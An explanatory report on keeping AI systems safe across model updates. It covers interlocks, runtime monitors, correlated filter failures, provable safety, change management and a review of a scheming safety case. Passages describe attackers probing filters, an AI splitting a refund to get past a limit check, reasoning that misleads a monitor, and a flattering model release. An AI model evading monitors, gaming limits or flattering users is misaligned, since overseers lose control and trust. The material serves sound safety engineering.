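A system can keep some safety properties through almost any change to its AI model if a separate, simpler part enforces them. This works for properties that ordinary code can check, such as a limit on payments, but not for vague ones, such as never giving harmful advice. Designers can also combine several safeguards, though the combination usually fails more often than multiplying their individual failure rates would suggest. Some researchers want to prove mathematically that an AI system is safe, but critics doubt that such a proof can cover enough of the real world.

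### The Therac-25

The Therac-25 was a computer-controlled machine that treated cancer patients with radiation. In six known accidents between June 1985 and January 1987, it gave patients massive overdoses, causing deaths and serious injuries (Leveson and Turner, 1993, *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents*). Hospitals in the United States and Canada had only 11 of the machines.

The Therac-25 could treat a patient directly with a weak electron beam, or aim a far more intense beam at a metal target to make X-rays. The intense beam was extremely dangerous if it reached the patient directly. Feitelson's slides in *An Investigation of the Therac-25 Accidents* trace the accidents to race conditions in how the software read the operator's input. A race condition is a fault that depends on the exact timing of events, so entries that had been harmless before could become dangerous.

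An older machine, the Therac-20, had the same software error that was involved in two of the deaths. It also had hardware interlocks, physical devices that stop the beam when the machine is set up wrongly, and *The Therac-25 Incidents* reports that these limited the error's effects. The Therac-25 had no such interlocks and, according to Hackaday's *Killed by a Machine* (2015), relied on the controlling computer alone for safety. Years of safe treatment with the Therac-20 were therefore poor evidence that its software was safe, because the interlocks had limited the harm the software could do.

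Repairing the Therac-25 after an accident did not solve the problem. A hospital's machine in Yakima, Washington, was modified in September 1985 because of an overdose elsewhere. Leveson and Turner recount that a woman treated on it that December developed a striped reddening of the skin, and nobody acknowledged a malfunction until after later accidents. A repair usually requires somebody to understand the fault first, but an interlock can protect patients from a fault that nobody has found yet.

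Engineers have only partly learned this lesson. In *The Therac-25*, a look back after 30 years, Leveson writes that where machines still have hardware backups, software often controls them.

### Limits and defaults outside the model

For an AI agent, the nearest thing to an interlock is a limit the agent cannot change. Examples are the refund assistant's limit check and a login that has no access to the payment service. Bloomfield and Rushby describe the general practice of partitioning, in which engineers separate the parts that prevent harm from the parts that do the ordinary work. The protective parts can then be small enough to check very thoroughly, and the rest can change more often as long as no change lets it bypass them.

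Designers also have to decide what happens when something is missing or broken. A fail-safe default is a response that avoids harm in that case, such as stopping a train when its control system fails. The table gives some possible defaults for the refund assistant.

| Event | Default that risks a loss | Fail-safe default |
|---|---|---|
| The record of approvals is unavailable | Pay the refund | Hold the refund |
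| A colleague adds a new tool | The tool can make payments at once | The tool cannot make payments until somebody grants permission |
| A tester raises the limit to 1,000 euros and forgets about it | The limit stays at 1,000 | The limit returns to 100 after an hour |
| An amount arrives without a currency | Treat it as euros | Reject it |

None of these defaults requires anyone to notice the error, but they will sometimes make honest customers wait for their money. If that happens every day, staff will be tempted to switch the defaults off, which is a reason to make the underlying failures rare too.

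Stopping can be unsafe. A car that switches off its controller on a motorway becomes more dangerous, and the first Ariane 5 was lost partly because its guidance units shut themselves down after an error. An agent that stops halfway through moving customer records could leave some of them in neither the old database nor the new one. The designer has to find a safe state for each task, and some tasks may not have one that a simple program can reach.

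### A simple monitor that can take over

A runtime monitor checks a system's actions while it runs and can block them. The computer scientist Lui Sha proposed a design called Simplex for systems that must keep working when the monitor intervenes. Crenshaw (2008) describes the system as switching between a complex, high-performance part and a simple, high-assurance part, which gives it the features of the first and the safety of the second. The complex part controls the system as long as its behaviour passes a check. If it fails the check, the simple part takes over.

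Sorting a list, an example Sha also uses, shows why this can work. Suppose a fast sorting program is too complicated to verify. A very short program can check that its output is in order and that no items are missing, and if either check fails, run a slow but simple sorting program instead. The final list is then correct even if the fast program is full of bugs. The system also needs a time limit in case the fast program never finishes.

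Aircraft already use the same idea. In an example from Sha (2008), an autopilot certified to the highest safety level takes its steering commands from a flight guidance system. The guidance system is so complex that its makers can certify it only to a lower level, but the whole flight control system must still meet the highest level.

The hard part is switching early enough. Suppose a trained model drives a test vehicle that must never hit a wall, and the fallback does nothing but brake. The motor cannot exceed a speed of v = 10 metres per second, and the brakes reduce the speed by a = 5 metres per second every second. The stopping distance is at most

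> v² ÷ 2a = 100 ÷ 10 = 10 metres

If the monitor checks the distance ten times a second, the vehicle can travel another metre between checks. The monitor therefore has to brake as soon as the wall is within 11 metres. The developer can replace the trained model every week without redoing this calculation, because it doesn't depend on how the model drives.

The monitor does make assumptions about the road. If ice halves the braking, the vehicle needs 20 metres to stop and would hit the wall at about 7 metres per second. *Safe AI* (Rueß and Burton, 2022) states the requirement for emergency braking as EB(S) ⊆ S, meaning that braking from any state in a set S of known safe states must lead to a state in S. Ice makes S smaller, so a monitor that still uses the old S will act too late.

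A monitor can also protect against operators' mistakes. *Towards Continuous Assurance with Formal Verification and Assurance Cases* (Abeywickrama, Fisher and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot that measures radiation in a nuclear store, supervised by a small controller. If the radiation passes one threshold, the controller slows the robot down. If it passes a higher one, the robot stops and waits for somebody to retrieve it. In both cases the controller ignores the operator's commands, so the operator cannot override it, whether by mistake or because they correctly suspect a broken sensor.

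### What a simple monitor cannot check

A simple monitor needs reliable information. Bloomfield and Rushby contrast a drone that must stay inside a permitted area with a self-driving car that must avoid pedestrians. Conventional navigation equipment can locate the drone, and a conventional guidance system can turn it back. But recognising a pedestrian usually takes a trained model, which nobody can verify in the same way. If the car's monitor relies on the same picture of the street as the main system, neither will protect a pedestrian missing from it.

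Designers can sometimes change a system's job so that safety depends less on the AI's abilities. Bloomfield and Rushby suggest giving a driverless shuttle bus its own track, so that it no longer needs sophisticated perception. Similarly, a shop could let its AI assistant pay refunds only to the card the customer originally used. Ordinary code can enforce this rule, which prevents a lot of fraud without anyone having to judge whether a customer is honest. The rule doesn't stop the assistant from giving bad advice.

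Simple monitors can also be too crude. In another of Bloomfield and Rushby's examples, a car's main system correctly recognises a cardboard box and prepares to drive over it, but the emergency system detects only an obstacle and brakes hard. They suggest adding a more sophisticated safety system between the two, which might change lanes early so that the emergency system rarely has to act.

A monitor that never changes can still offer less protection after the model it checks is updated. Suppose the monitor misses one forbidden payment in 1,000. If the old model attempts ten such payments a year, one will get through every 100 years on average. If the updated model is more persistent and attempts 1,000 a year, about one will get through every year. Developers should therefore count how often the monitor intervenes and treat a sudden rise after an update as a warning, even if the monitor has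 blocked every attempt they know about.

### Several safeguards and their shared failures

Nuclear power stations usually have several layers of protection. According to Bloomfield and Rushby, a control system runs the plant, a limitation system intervenes to keep it within safe bounds without stopping it, and a shutdown system stops it if the limitation system fails. Only the shutdown system has to meet the full safety target. The limitation system is still valuable because it reduces the number of emergency shutdowns, which are expensive and disruptive.

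It is tempting to multiply the layers' failure rates. If two filters each miss 1% of harmful requests, and their misses are unrelated, both miss 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000. But filters often share some of their misses, which are then common-cause failures. Let p be the share that each filter misses, and β the fraction of those misses that are shared. If the remaining misses are independent, the share that gets past both is approximately

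> β·p + ((1 − β)·p)²

With p = 0.01 and β = 0.1, this is 0.001 + 0.000081, or about 0.11%. That is about 11 times the 0.01% obtained by multiplying the two miss rates, even though nine-tenths of each filter's misses are independent of the other's. The table extends the calculation to a third filter, assuming that all the filters share the same fraction of misses.

| Filters | No shared misses | 1% shared | 10% shared |
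|---|---|---|---|
| One | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| Two | 0.01% | 0.02% | 0.11% |
| Three | 0.0001% | 0.01% | 0.10% |

When two filters share 10% of their misses, adding a third hardly helps. Reducing the shared fraction to 1% makes the two filters about five times better. A developer with two filters should therefore look for what they have in common, such as training data or a supplier, before buying a third.

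AI safeguards can be linked in ways that are easy to miss. Anthropic found in September 2026 that a model's mistaken reasoning could also mislead a monitor that read it. A second monitor that checks only actions and outside records would avoid this weakness, but it would miss any useful warnings in the reasoning.

Developers can look for shared misses by running both filters on the same harmful requests. If each misses 100 out of 10,000, they should share about one miss if their failures are independent, and about 11 if the shared fraction is 10%. Such tests can reveal that failures are not independent, but Bloomfield and Rushby consider it infeasible to confirm independence to a high standard this way. Some situations are hard for every safeguard, and people designing tests may not think of them. For example, it is unlikely that any test set included the San Francisco accident in which a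 human driver hit a pedestrian and threw her under the wheels of a driverless taxi, which dragged her several yards.

Combining filters protects less against attackers, because they search for requests that every filter misses. Suppose it takes about 100 attempts to get past each of two filters on its own. If the attacker can tell which filter blocked a request and can work on each filter separately, getting past both might take about 200 attempts rather than 10,000.

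Paying for a second safeguard can also leave less money for the first. *Using Simplicity to Control Complexity*, a set of slides by Foo, summarises Sha's finding that dividing a development budget among different versions of a program can either raise or lower the reliability of the whole. On this account, it matters more to have one simple, reliable part that protects the critical functions.

### The case for proving safety

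A monitor made of ordinary code can come with a proof that it works, and some researchers want proofs for much more of the system. Tegmark and Omohundro (2023) point out in *Provably Safe Systems* that even a superintelligent AI cannot prove a false theorem, and that cheap, reliable hardware can check a proof. People would not have to trust the AI that wrote the proof.

Tegmark and Omohundro propose requiring an AI to prove that its program or action meets a specification. Secure hardware would not run anything without such a proof. A DNA synthesis machine, for example, would not operate without a proof of safety. They expect that most programs in use would not be neural networks, whose inner workings look too messy to verify. AI would discover useful methods and then rewrite them as code with proofs. They call this the only path that guarantees control of very advanced AI.

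*Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) describes a broader family of methods, each with three components. A world model is a mathematical description of how the AI's outputs affect its surroundings. A safety specification defines which effects are acceptable. A verifier shows that the AI meets the specification if the world model is right. In the braking example, the world model consists of the top speed, the brakes and the time between checks. The specification is that the vehicle never reaches the wall, and the verifier is the arithmetic.

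Each component can be more or less rigorous. A world model might be a trained simulator that nobody understands, a set of equations that experts have audited, or a description derived from the laws of physics. Dalrymple and colleagues rank verifiers from 0 to 10 and consider only levels 8 to 10 strong enough. Those levels include bounds on the chance of failure and full proofs.

One argument is that tests can always miss a serious fault, whereas deeper understanding can make a whole class of failures rare. The example given is American bridges. About a quarter of those built in the 1870s collapsed within the decade, while the modern rate is below 0.4% per decade. This is a good argument for theory but a weaker one for proof, because engineers achieved the improvement with calculations and generous margins, without a formal guarantee that any bridge would stand.

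### Proofs about a model of the world

Dickson (2024), in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety*, objects that mathematical proofs are about symbols, while people want safety in the physical world. For example, engineers used formal methods to check the software that landed the Perseverance rover on Mars in 2021. This guaranteed against faults in the program's internal design, but not against a broken transistor or a failed landing. Dickson cites an estimate that software accounts for about 20% of the risk in Mars missions, so perfect software would leave most of the risk in place.

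Living things are far harder to describe. According to Dickson, one of the most advanced cell simulations of 2022 covered 20 minutes in the life of a specially simplified cell. A human body has about 36 trillion cells, so nobody will soon be able to predict how a new virus would affect a person by simulating the whole body.

Ammann's *In Response to Critiques of Guaranteed Safe AI* argues that a world model can be vague and still be true. A model that predicts only that a temperature will stay below 50 degrees is enough if 50 degrees is safe. For viruses, Ammann proposes checking whether any viral protein could help the virus enter a human cell, and refusing to make the virus if one could. This would also block some useful gene therapies. In *Formal Verification is Overrated*, Hatfield-Dodds thinks biologists are nowhere near being able to make this kind of prediction, and notes that the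 function of much human RNA is still unknown.

Omohundro suggests a more practical answer in the discussion below Ammann's article. A biosafety board would list the permitted DNA sequences, and the proof would only have to show that the machine makes nothing else. That seems achievable, but it leaves the board with the difficult judgement of which sequences are safe. If the board lists a dangerous sequence by mistake, the machine will make it even though the proof is correct.

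Errors in the world model also add up over time. Dalrymple and colleagues consider a model that has a chance of at most ε of being wrong at each step. A system with a valid proof for n steps will then stay safe in the real world with probability of at least

> (1 − ε)ⁿ

If ε is 0.001, the guaranteed probability of staying safe is about 90% over 100 steps but only 37% over 1,000. The actual probability may be higher, because a wrong model doesn't always lead to harm. Still, this drop is a good reason to prove safety for short periods and check again often.

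Ammann describes a version of Simplex that needs very short periods. The complex controller only has to keep the system in a state from which the simple one can recover, and the verifier only has to check two steps ahead. If the second step might lead to an unrecoverable state, the simple controller takes over after the first.

Dalrymple and colleagues also want a monitor that looks for signs that the world model is wrong, with a trustworthy backup ready to take over. A critic commenting on Ammann's article called such monitoring an excellent idea, but "entirely pointless" if there were really a guarantee. The word "guarantee" invites this complaint, but every proof of this kind depends on assumptions. A monitor that detects ice on the road is useful because the braking calculation is wrong on ice. Martinez Suñe adds that the approach does not have to promise a failure rate of zero, since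 the specification can allow a small probability of harm.

### Cost and specification

The effort required used to be one of the main objections to proof. Tegmark and Omohundro describe the work behind seL4, a small operating-system core with proofs of its properties, as a "gargantuan effort". In 2023 they expected AI to make such work fast and cheap, which looks much more plausible now that AI produces machine-checked proofs of research mathematics. Proving things about a large program is different, since much of the work is tedious rather than deep, but AI should help with that too.

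Young argues in *On the Computational, Informational, and Physical Foundations for AI Safety* that even simplified versions of a system verifying its own meaning are NP-complete, meaning that no known method solves them quickly in every case. Such verification may still be practical. Checking whether a logical formula can be true is also NP-complete, yet chip makers have routinely used programs that do this for more than 20 years.

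AI has done much less to solve the problem of specification. Leveson and Turner noted that the Therac-25 accidents were unusual in involving coding errors, and that most computer-related accidents came from errors in the requirements, such as failing to cover a situation that nobody had considered. A proof that the code met its requirements would not have prevented those accidents. Such a proof would also not help the refund assistant's shop if the rule limits each payment and the assistant splits a refund into three payments.

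Tegmark and Omohundro want people to keep control of the specification, with help from AI. Ammann suggests using AI to search for surprising consequences, and an AI might well have found the three-part refund. But somebody still has to decide whether such a consequence is acceptable, and people disagree about that for broad terms such as "harm". Ammann accepts that the approach is unpromising for chatbots because natural language is so open-ended. The approach is better suited to electrical grids and supply chains, where people understand the system well and can say what they want from it.

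Bloomfield and Rushby call proposals for guaranteed safe AI "speculative". That is fair for the most ambitious ones, such as proving that an AI will never harm anyone, but too harsh for proving that a computer admits only users with valid credentials, which both groups of advocates propose as an early step.

### Verification after every change

Fine-tuning a model voids any proof about its weights, but replacing the model doesn't affect a proof about separate code, such as the limit check. Either kind of proof can become outdated when only the system's surroundings change.

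Dickson adds that customers can't easily tell whether a proof describes the machine in front of them. This is even harder with a chatbot on a distant server, because the company could replace it without telling them. Dickson concludes that such proofs would need continuous inspections, which AI companies are unlikely to welcome. Tegmark and Omohundro propose hardware that checks each program's proof before running it, but the hardware would then need to be inspected too.

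Dalrymple and colleagues propose that permission to operate should expire. Unless the verifier reapproves the system within a set period, the system shuts down or switches to a safe mode. This makes verification fail-safe, because a forgotten check has the same result. They also expect repeated checks to take less work over time, because the same specification and verification method can serve many versions of the system.

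Abeywickrama and colleagues propose one such process. Each claim in the safety argument is linked to its evidence, with an estimate of what that evidence would cost to replace. After an update, engineers sort the claims into valid, invalid and uncertain, and renew the evidence for the last two groups, weighing cost and danger. While the system runs, monitors test its assumptions and reopen a claim if one fails.

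So far they have built only the part that applies before the system goes into use. When engineers change certain specifications or get new results, their software rewrites the matching part of the safety argument. Results from their other verification tool still have to be linked by hand. The parts for monitoring and updates exist only as an untested design.

The method would suit the refund assistant quite well. If the shop adds a payment tool for phone wallets, the proof that the card limit check handles single payments correctly is still valid. The claim that every refund goes through that check becomes invalid, and the claim that the model asks a supervisor about large refunds becomes uncertain. The shop can settle the invalid claim by changing the connections and verifying them again, which may take an afternoon. It has to test the model with the new tool to assess the uncertain claim,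 and those tests will give only an estimate.

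## How do other industries control change, and would their rules work for AI?

Industries that run hazardous equipment require an assessment of each change before it is made, approval from a named person, and a check before restarting. Most of these rules would work for AI, and regulators already apply versions of them to medical software and cars. The main difficulty is assessing the change, because nobody can calculate what a new model version will do to a service the way an engineer can calculate what a new pipe will do to a chemical plant.

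### The bypass at Flixborough

On 1 June 1974, an explosion destroyed a chemical works at Flixborough in England. It killed 28 people, 18 of them in the control room, and damaged about 1,800 houses. The official inquiry (Department of Employment, *The Flixborough disaster*, 1975) blamed a temporary modification to a plant that was otherwise well designed and well built.

Part of the plant pumped hot cyclohexane, a liquid comparable to petrol, through six reactors in a row. On 27 March, staff found a leak in the fifth reactor, and the next morning they found a crack about six feet long in its outer shell. They met that day and decided to take the reactor out, bridge the gap with a pipe and restart. The plant was running again by 1 April.

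The openings were 28 inches wide, but the largest suitable pipe on site measured 20 inches. Engineers calculated that a pipe of this size could carry the flow and, if straight, withstand the pressure. But the two openings were at different heights, so the workshop built a pipe with two bends, and nobody redid the calculation. The only drawing was in chalk on the workshop floor. Flexible joints called bellows connected the pipe to the reactors. At working pressure, the liquid pushed on the bellows with a force of about 38 tonnes, which tended to buckle the pipe at its bends. The bellows makers' published guide clearly warned against this arrangement without proper supports, but the engineers did not consult it.

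They tested the pipe, but only for leaks and at barely more than working pressure. According to The Chemical Engineer's *Flixborough 50 Years On*, later calculations showed that the bellows would very probably fail at about 10.3 bar, below the 11 bar at which the plant's safety valve opened. The inquiry concluded that a test to the British standard would almost certainly have broken the pipe and so prevented the disaster. The pipe held for two months, then failed when the pressure and temperature rose somewhat higher than before.

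Accounts differ on what caused the bypass to burst. HSE's *Flixborough (Nypro UK) Explosion 1st June 1974*, a summary by Britain's safety regulator, gives a fire on a smaller pipe nearby as a possible cause. The inquiry had considered that theory at length and rejected it, as the minister told Parliament in Hansard (1975). Even if the fire came first, the company had still installed a pipe of unknown strength.

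The inquiry found no evidence that anybody knowingly put production before safety. But because the staff wanted to restart, they treated the bypass as a routine plumbing job. The post of works engineer was vacant, and no one else on site had both the knowledge and the authority to object. A review procedure would have helped only if somebody had realised that this job needed review.

### Management of change

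Mundy, in *Flixborough 50 Years On*, notes that few people in 1974 appreciated the idea now called management of change. In the United States it became a legal duty for chemical plants through OSHA's *Process Safety Management of Highly Hazardous Chemicals; Explosives and Blasting Agents* (1992). The current text, in eCFR's *Process safety management of highly hazardous chemicals*, covers changes to chemicals, technology, equipment, procedures and buildings. Before any such change, the employer must address five things:

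1. the technical basis for the change
2. its effect on safety and health
3. any changes needed to operating procedures
4. how long the change is to last
5. who has to authorise it.

The employer must then update the plant's documents, and inform and train the affected workers before the process restarts. If the change alters the recorded safety information, someone must also confirm before start-up that the equipment matches its design and that the procedures are ready.

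At Flixborough, the first item would have required a calculation for the pipe that the workshop actually built. The fifth might have drawn attention to the vacant post. But people can fill in a form badly, and an engineer who thinks a job is only plumbing will write "none" under effects on safety.

The rule also guards against the slow build-up of changes that each looked harmless. The employer must certify every year that operating procedures are current, and a team must update the plant's hazard analysis at least every five years. The team must include an employee with experience of the specific process.

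The rule exempts one kind of change, a "replacement in kind", which satisfies the design specification. An example is a new pump that meets the same requirements as the worn-out one. Without this exemption the rule would be unworkable, because plants replace parts all the time.

The exemption is also the hardest part of the rule to apply to AI, because no model has a specification that covers all the behaviour its users depend on. A new version could match the old one on every benchmark and still split a refund into three payments, so an operator should never treat a new version, or a compressed copy of the same model, as a replacement in kind. Moving identical weights to an identical server is a better candidate for the exemption, but the infrastructure bugs that made Claude's answers worse in 2025 are a reason to still run a quick test.

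### Rules that already reach AI

In the United States, the maker of a medical device must generally apply to the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) again before making a change that could significantly affect safety or effectiveness, which is a slow way to improve software that gets better with new data. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024, reissued August 2025) describes an alternative. The maker submits a plan for future changes, which the FDA reviews together with the device. The plan lists the intended changes, sets out how the maker will develop and test each one, and assesses the benefits and risks.

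The maker fixes the pass criteria in advance and can release a planned change that meets them without another application. If retraining fails or the results fall short, the plan no longer covers the change, and selling a device that departs from its plan is generally illegal. To guard against gradual decline, the FDA requires makers who seek approval by comparing a new device with an existing one to use the version the FDA reviewed, not one later updated under a plan.

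*Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System* describes a real update of this kind, to a program called Fibresolve that helps diagnose a lung disease. The new version had to meet the same targets as the original for identifying patients with the disease and patients without it. The developers made sure that no patient's data was in both the training set and the test set, and checked that the new version was no worse than the old one for particular groups of patients.

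Fibresolve answers one medical question, so two main targets cover much of what needs checking. A general-purpose assistant answers millions of questions, many of which have no agreed right answer. The FDA's plans don't cover such a wide range of uses anyway. *Regulatory and scientific frameworks for AI-driven biosensor technologies in antimicrobial resistance monitoring* stresses that they do not permit new intended uses or unrestricted replacement of the model.

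Few companies have used predetermined change control plans (PCCPs) so far. Eglovitch (2026), in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices*, reports that only 43 of 794 AI devices authorised from 2023 to 2025 (5.4%) had one. The researchers who did the count could not identify the reasons. One reason may be that the FDA issued its final guidance only in December 2024, after it had authorised many of these devices. It is also hard for a company to describe improvements it has not thought of yet.

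United Nations Regulation 156, which applies to vehicle software in the European Union, Japan and elsewhere, relies more on the manufacturer's process. An authority certifies that process for up to three years. The manufacturer has to record whether each update affects an approved system and which other systems depend on the updated one. If an update sent over the air fails halfway, the car must be able to restore the previous version or go into a safe state.

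Under the EU's AI Act, a "substantial modification" to a high-risk system is a change that the provider did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance with the Act or alters the system's intended purpose. *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* explains that such a change requires a new assessment, but changes that the provider defined and documented beforehand do not. The Act does not specify how detailed that documentation must be. If "retraining to improve accuracy" is enough, the exception could cover nearly any change.

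The Act's main duties for high-risk systems were due to start in August 2026, or August 2027 for AI inside regulated products. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing these dates to no later than December 2027 and August 2028 respectively.

| Rule | What the first approval or assessment covers | What calls for a new one |
|---|---|---|
| FDA change plan | The device, plus a list of planned changes and the tests they must pass | A significant change that is not on the list or fails its tests |
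| UN Regulation 156 | The manufacturer's process for updates, and the vehicle type | An update that affects an approved system, or the end of the certificate's three years |
| EU AI Act | The system, plus any changes the provider defined in advance | An unplanned change that affects compliance or purpose |

For a general-purpose model, certifying the process is more practical than listing the changes, since nobody could write the list. But a certificate for a process is weak evidence about any particular version. For example, OpenAI followed its release process and still launched a version of GPT-4o that flattered users.

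None of these rules would cover the refund assistant, because it is not a medical device or part of a car, and paying refunds is not on the EU's list of high-risk uses. Any change-control procedure the shop adopted would be voluntary.

### Keeping a safety case valid

A safety case is a structured argument that a given system is safe enough for a given use, made up of claims, evidence for them, and the reasoning that connects the two. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) describes the traditional practice, in which engineers finish the argument before certification and it mostly stands until the next design change. Aircraft software is frozen during that time. But the operator of an AI system may not control when it changes, because a supplier can update the model without notice.

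To keep a safety case valid, its owner has to know which evidence supports each claim and which version of the system that evidence came from. Otherwise the owner can't tell which claims an update affects, and has to treat either all of them or none of them as in doubt. Abeywickrama and colleagues propose giving each claim a version number that goes up when somebody renews its evidence. They would also give each claim a confidence score and reopen the claim if its score falls below a threshold such as 0.95. The threshold is useful only if the score is meaningful, and most of the evidence about a language model is hard to convert into a number.

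The case also has to state where it stops applying. The shop could claim that its assistant asks a supervisor about large refunds, as long as the assistant runs on one named model version, serves customers in English or German, and uses only the card payment tool. If the shop starts selling in Poland, the claim lapses, even if nobody has changed the software. The claim could also have an expiry date.

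Some triggers for reassessment have to come from measurements, because the shop won't know about every change. It might reopen the case if the limit check suddenly holds twice as many payments as usual, or if complaints about refunds rise by half.

Lee and colleagues reviewed 112 studies of safety cases and related arguments. No more than 10% connected their claims to monitoring in operation and to decisions about what to do next. Many also did not specify how recent or independent the evidence had to be.

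Their own template for an update starts with the claim that a system "remains acceptably safe after update U". The developer supports this claim by showing that the update followed a formal change procedure, that safety tests found no statistically significant decline from the previous version, and that ongoing measurements stay within limits set beforehand. The developer also includes a record of who approved the update.

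The second condition is weaker than it looks. Suppose the old version fails 4 safety tests out of 200 and the new one fails 8. The failure rate has doubled, but the difference is not statistically significant, so the update passes. Running fewer tests would make it even easier to pass. A better rule would require developers to decide in advance how large a decline is tolerable, and then run enough tests to rule out a larger one.

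In their case study, Lee and colleagues consider an AI that replaces one of two people who score bids for government contracts, and they set a limit of 5% inconsistency in advance. Inconsistency was 2.8% with the AI and 3.0% with two people. But a system with 4.9% would also have passed, which is hard to reconcile with the claim that the new process is no worse than the old one, so the limit itself needs to be justified.

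Abeywickrama and colleagues cite earlier research which found that people maintain safety cases largely by hand, which is costly and error-prone, and that analyses of a change tend to be too pessimistic about how much of the case it affects. For a new language model, though, a pessimistic estimate is probably right.

### What reviewers missed in Google DeepMind's safety case

Google DeepMind argues in a published safety case that its model Gemini 2.5 Pro cannot cause severe harm through scheming, which means covertly pursuing aims its developers did not intend. The company reasons that a model would need both exceptional stealth and a basic awareness of its own situation to do so, and that tests suggest Gemini 2.5 Pro lacks them.

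Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues (2026), in *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case*, examined this argument from outside. They praised it for being unusually explicit, but could not find several things that a reader would need in order to tell whether a later change had made it invalid:

- **The system.** It was unclear whether the claim covered only the language model or also its tools, long-term memory and filters.
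- **The setting.** The case applied to "internal deployment", which might mean a small research team or Google's roughly 185,000 employees.
- **The harm.** The case did not define "severe harm", so the reviewers had to choose their own threshold, which included losses above $1 billion.
- **The period of validity.** The case did not explain what behaviour would show that it no longer held.

Without the first two, nobody can tell whether the argument still covers the model once it is given a new tool or a new department starts using it.

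The last gap matters most for updates. According to the model card for Gemini 2.5 Pro, if a model stays below an alert threshold for a dangerous capability, Google DeepMind assumes that the models it develops before the next regular test will not reach the capability either. Barrett and colleagues object that the company is trying to improve some of the underlying abilities because they make its products more useful. Fixed intervals are reasonable for inspecting a pipe that corrodes at a known rate, but less suitable for testing a model whose developer is trying to speed up the change.

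The reviewers also questioned Google DeepMind's assumption that people under ordinary oversight cannot cause severe harm. Google DeepMind had inferred from it that an AI would need exceptional stealth to do so. Two software failures did serious damage even though nobody was hiding anything. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty configuration update that crashed 8.5 million Windows computers. In August 2012 a bad software deployment led the trading firm Knight Capital to send more than four million orders in 45 minutes and lose over $460 million.

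Knight Capital's loss was below the reviewers' $1 billion threshold, but CrowdStrike's update caused about $2 billion in losses in Britain alone. Both companies failed to control a change, and an AI agent with permission to release software could make the same mistake through carelessness.

The reviewers could not establish whether Google DeepMind had relied on the case to deploy the model or had published it as research, and they judged it by the stricter standard for deployment. They had little contact with the company, so some of the missing material may exist but be unpublished. One reviewer, Robin Bloomfield, also helped develop the method they used, though the lack of a definition of the system would be a gap under any method.

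The review took six people about one day a week for three months. A service that replaces its model every week would go through a dozen versions in that time. A review on this scale can therefore examine the general argument and the process for updates, but not each release.

### When AI companies test again

The leading companies' safety frameworks also contain triggers for new tests. Google DeepMind combines regular intervals with alert thresholds. Anthropic's policy of October 2024 required a full assessment when a model had four times the effective compute (computing power adjusted for better training methods) of the last one assessed, or after six months' worth of improvements in fine-tuning and similar techniques. OpenAI's framework of April 2025 covers new frontier models and smaller updates with unexpectedly large capability gains. It also covers significant changes in how the company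 makes a model available, such as letting customers fine-tune it, if the earlier report no longer reasonably applies.

OpenAI's last trigger is the closest to management of change in a chemical plant, because it can apply when the model is the same and only its surroundings are different. It also depends most on judgement. A fourfold increase in compute is much easier to check, but it's a poor guide to whether a model has become less safe, because fine-tuning can sharply lower a model's refusal rate while using very little compute.

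These triggers are mainly for dangerous new abilities, so an update that leaves a model equally able but less careful may not set them off. The companies run other tests before a release, as OpenAI's cancellation of GPT-6.1 Astra showed. But an operator cannot assume that a supplier who followed its framework has tested for the behaviour that matters in the operator's service.

### A new model for the refund assistant

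Suppose the AI company tells the shop that it will retire the current model in 60 days, and offers a newer version. The shop can't count on such notice, so it should ask for it in its contract and have its software check every day which version is in use.

The technical basis for the change is that the old model is being retired. To assess the effect on safety, the shop reviews the claims in its safety case.

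| Claim | Status with the new model | What the shop does |
|---|---|---|
| No single payment above 100 euros goes through without an approval mark | Valid | Confirms that nobody has changed the limit check or its connections |
| The assistant pays each refund in one piece | Uncertain | Replays 400 recorded requests for more than 100 euros |
| The assistant asks a supervisor about large refunds | Uncertain | Uses the same 400 requests, and adds customers who argue |
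| The supervisor has time to read each request | Uncertain | Counts how many requests the new model passes on during a trial |

The shop writes down its pass criteria before it runs any tests. One is that the assistant must not split any refund in the 400 requests. If it splits three, the shop will be under some pressure to pass it anyway, because the deadline is approaching and three is a small number. The staff at Flixborough were under similar pressure.

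The shop cannot repair the model itself, and a firm instruction might work on these three requests but fail on others. It therefore changes the limit check to add up all the payments on an order, so that splitting a refund no longer gets around the limit, whichever model the shop uses. This second change must also go through the procedure, but a programmer can verify it in an afternoon.

Next, the shop gives the new model to 5% of its customers for two weeks. The software then goes back to the old model unless somebody extends the trial, so a forgotten trial cannot become permanent. The manager responsible for the shop's losses, rather than the team that wants the new features, authorises the change. The shop also names a deputy in case that manager is away.

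On the morning of the trial, somebody checks that the limit is 100 euros, that every payment tool goes through the check, that the supervisors know what has changed, and that the old model still works. After day 60 the shop can't go back to the old model, so it needs another fallback by then, probably sending every refund to a person. It should test that fallback while the old model is still available.

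The procedure might take a few people a week or two. That is reasonable for a model that changes twice a year, but hardly anyone would do it for one that changes every week.

### What carries over to AI

The administrative parts of change control carry over well to AI. An operator can write down the reason for a change, name the person who approves it, give a temporary change an end date and check the settings before restarting, without understanding how the model works. These steps would have helped with several of the failures in live services, such as the return of Grok's old instructions.

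Inspection carries over to AI much less well. The bypass at Flixborough was a separate object, so engineers could have calculated its strength or tested it at a higher pressure than it would ever face in use. An AI model has no separate part that holds the refund policy, so the operator has to test the model's behaviour and accept the tests' statistical limits.

A change to an AI model is also harder to contain. A new pump mostly affects the equipment connected to it, and engineers have diagrams of the connections, whereas new weights can alter any answer the model gives. Operators can limit some of these effects by putting the important limits in ordinary code, as the shop did.

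One response to the pace of AI updates is to slow down, since frequent updates are partly a commercial choice and an operator can often keep the same version for months. But delaying updates also has risks. The National Academies argue that a system operating in an open world will meet things it has never encountered, such as new kinds of vehicle, and must be retrained to deal with them. Attackers also find new methods of attack, and if a company takes six weeks to approve a fix, its users remain exposed during that time.

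A sensible compromise is to make the speed of approval depend on what the change does. Operators could allow an urgent change at once if it only restricts the AI, for instance by switching off a tool or lowering a limit, and review it the next day. Changes that add a tool, raise a limit or replace the model would wait for the full procedure. Edits to the model's instructions are awkward because they are quick to make and their effects are hard to predict. They should at least go through a short automatic test of the kind that would probably have caught Grok's fault.

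## Can the organisations that run AI be reliable enough?

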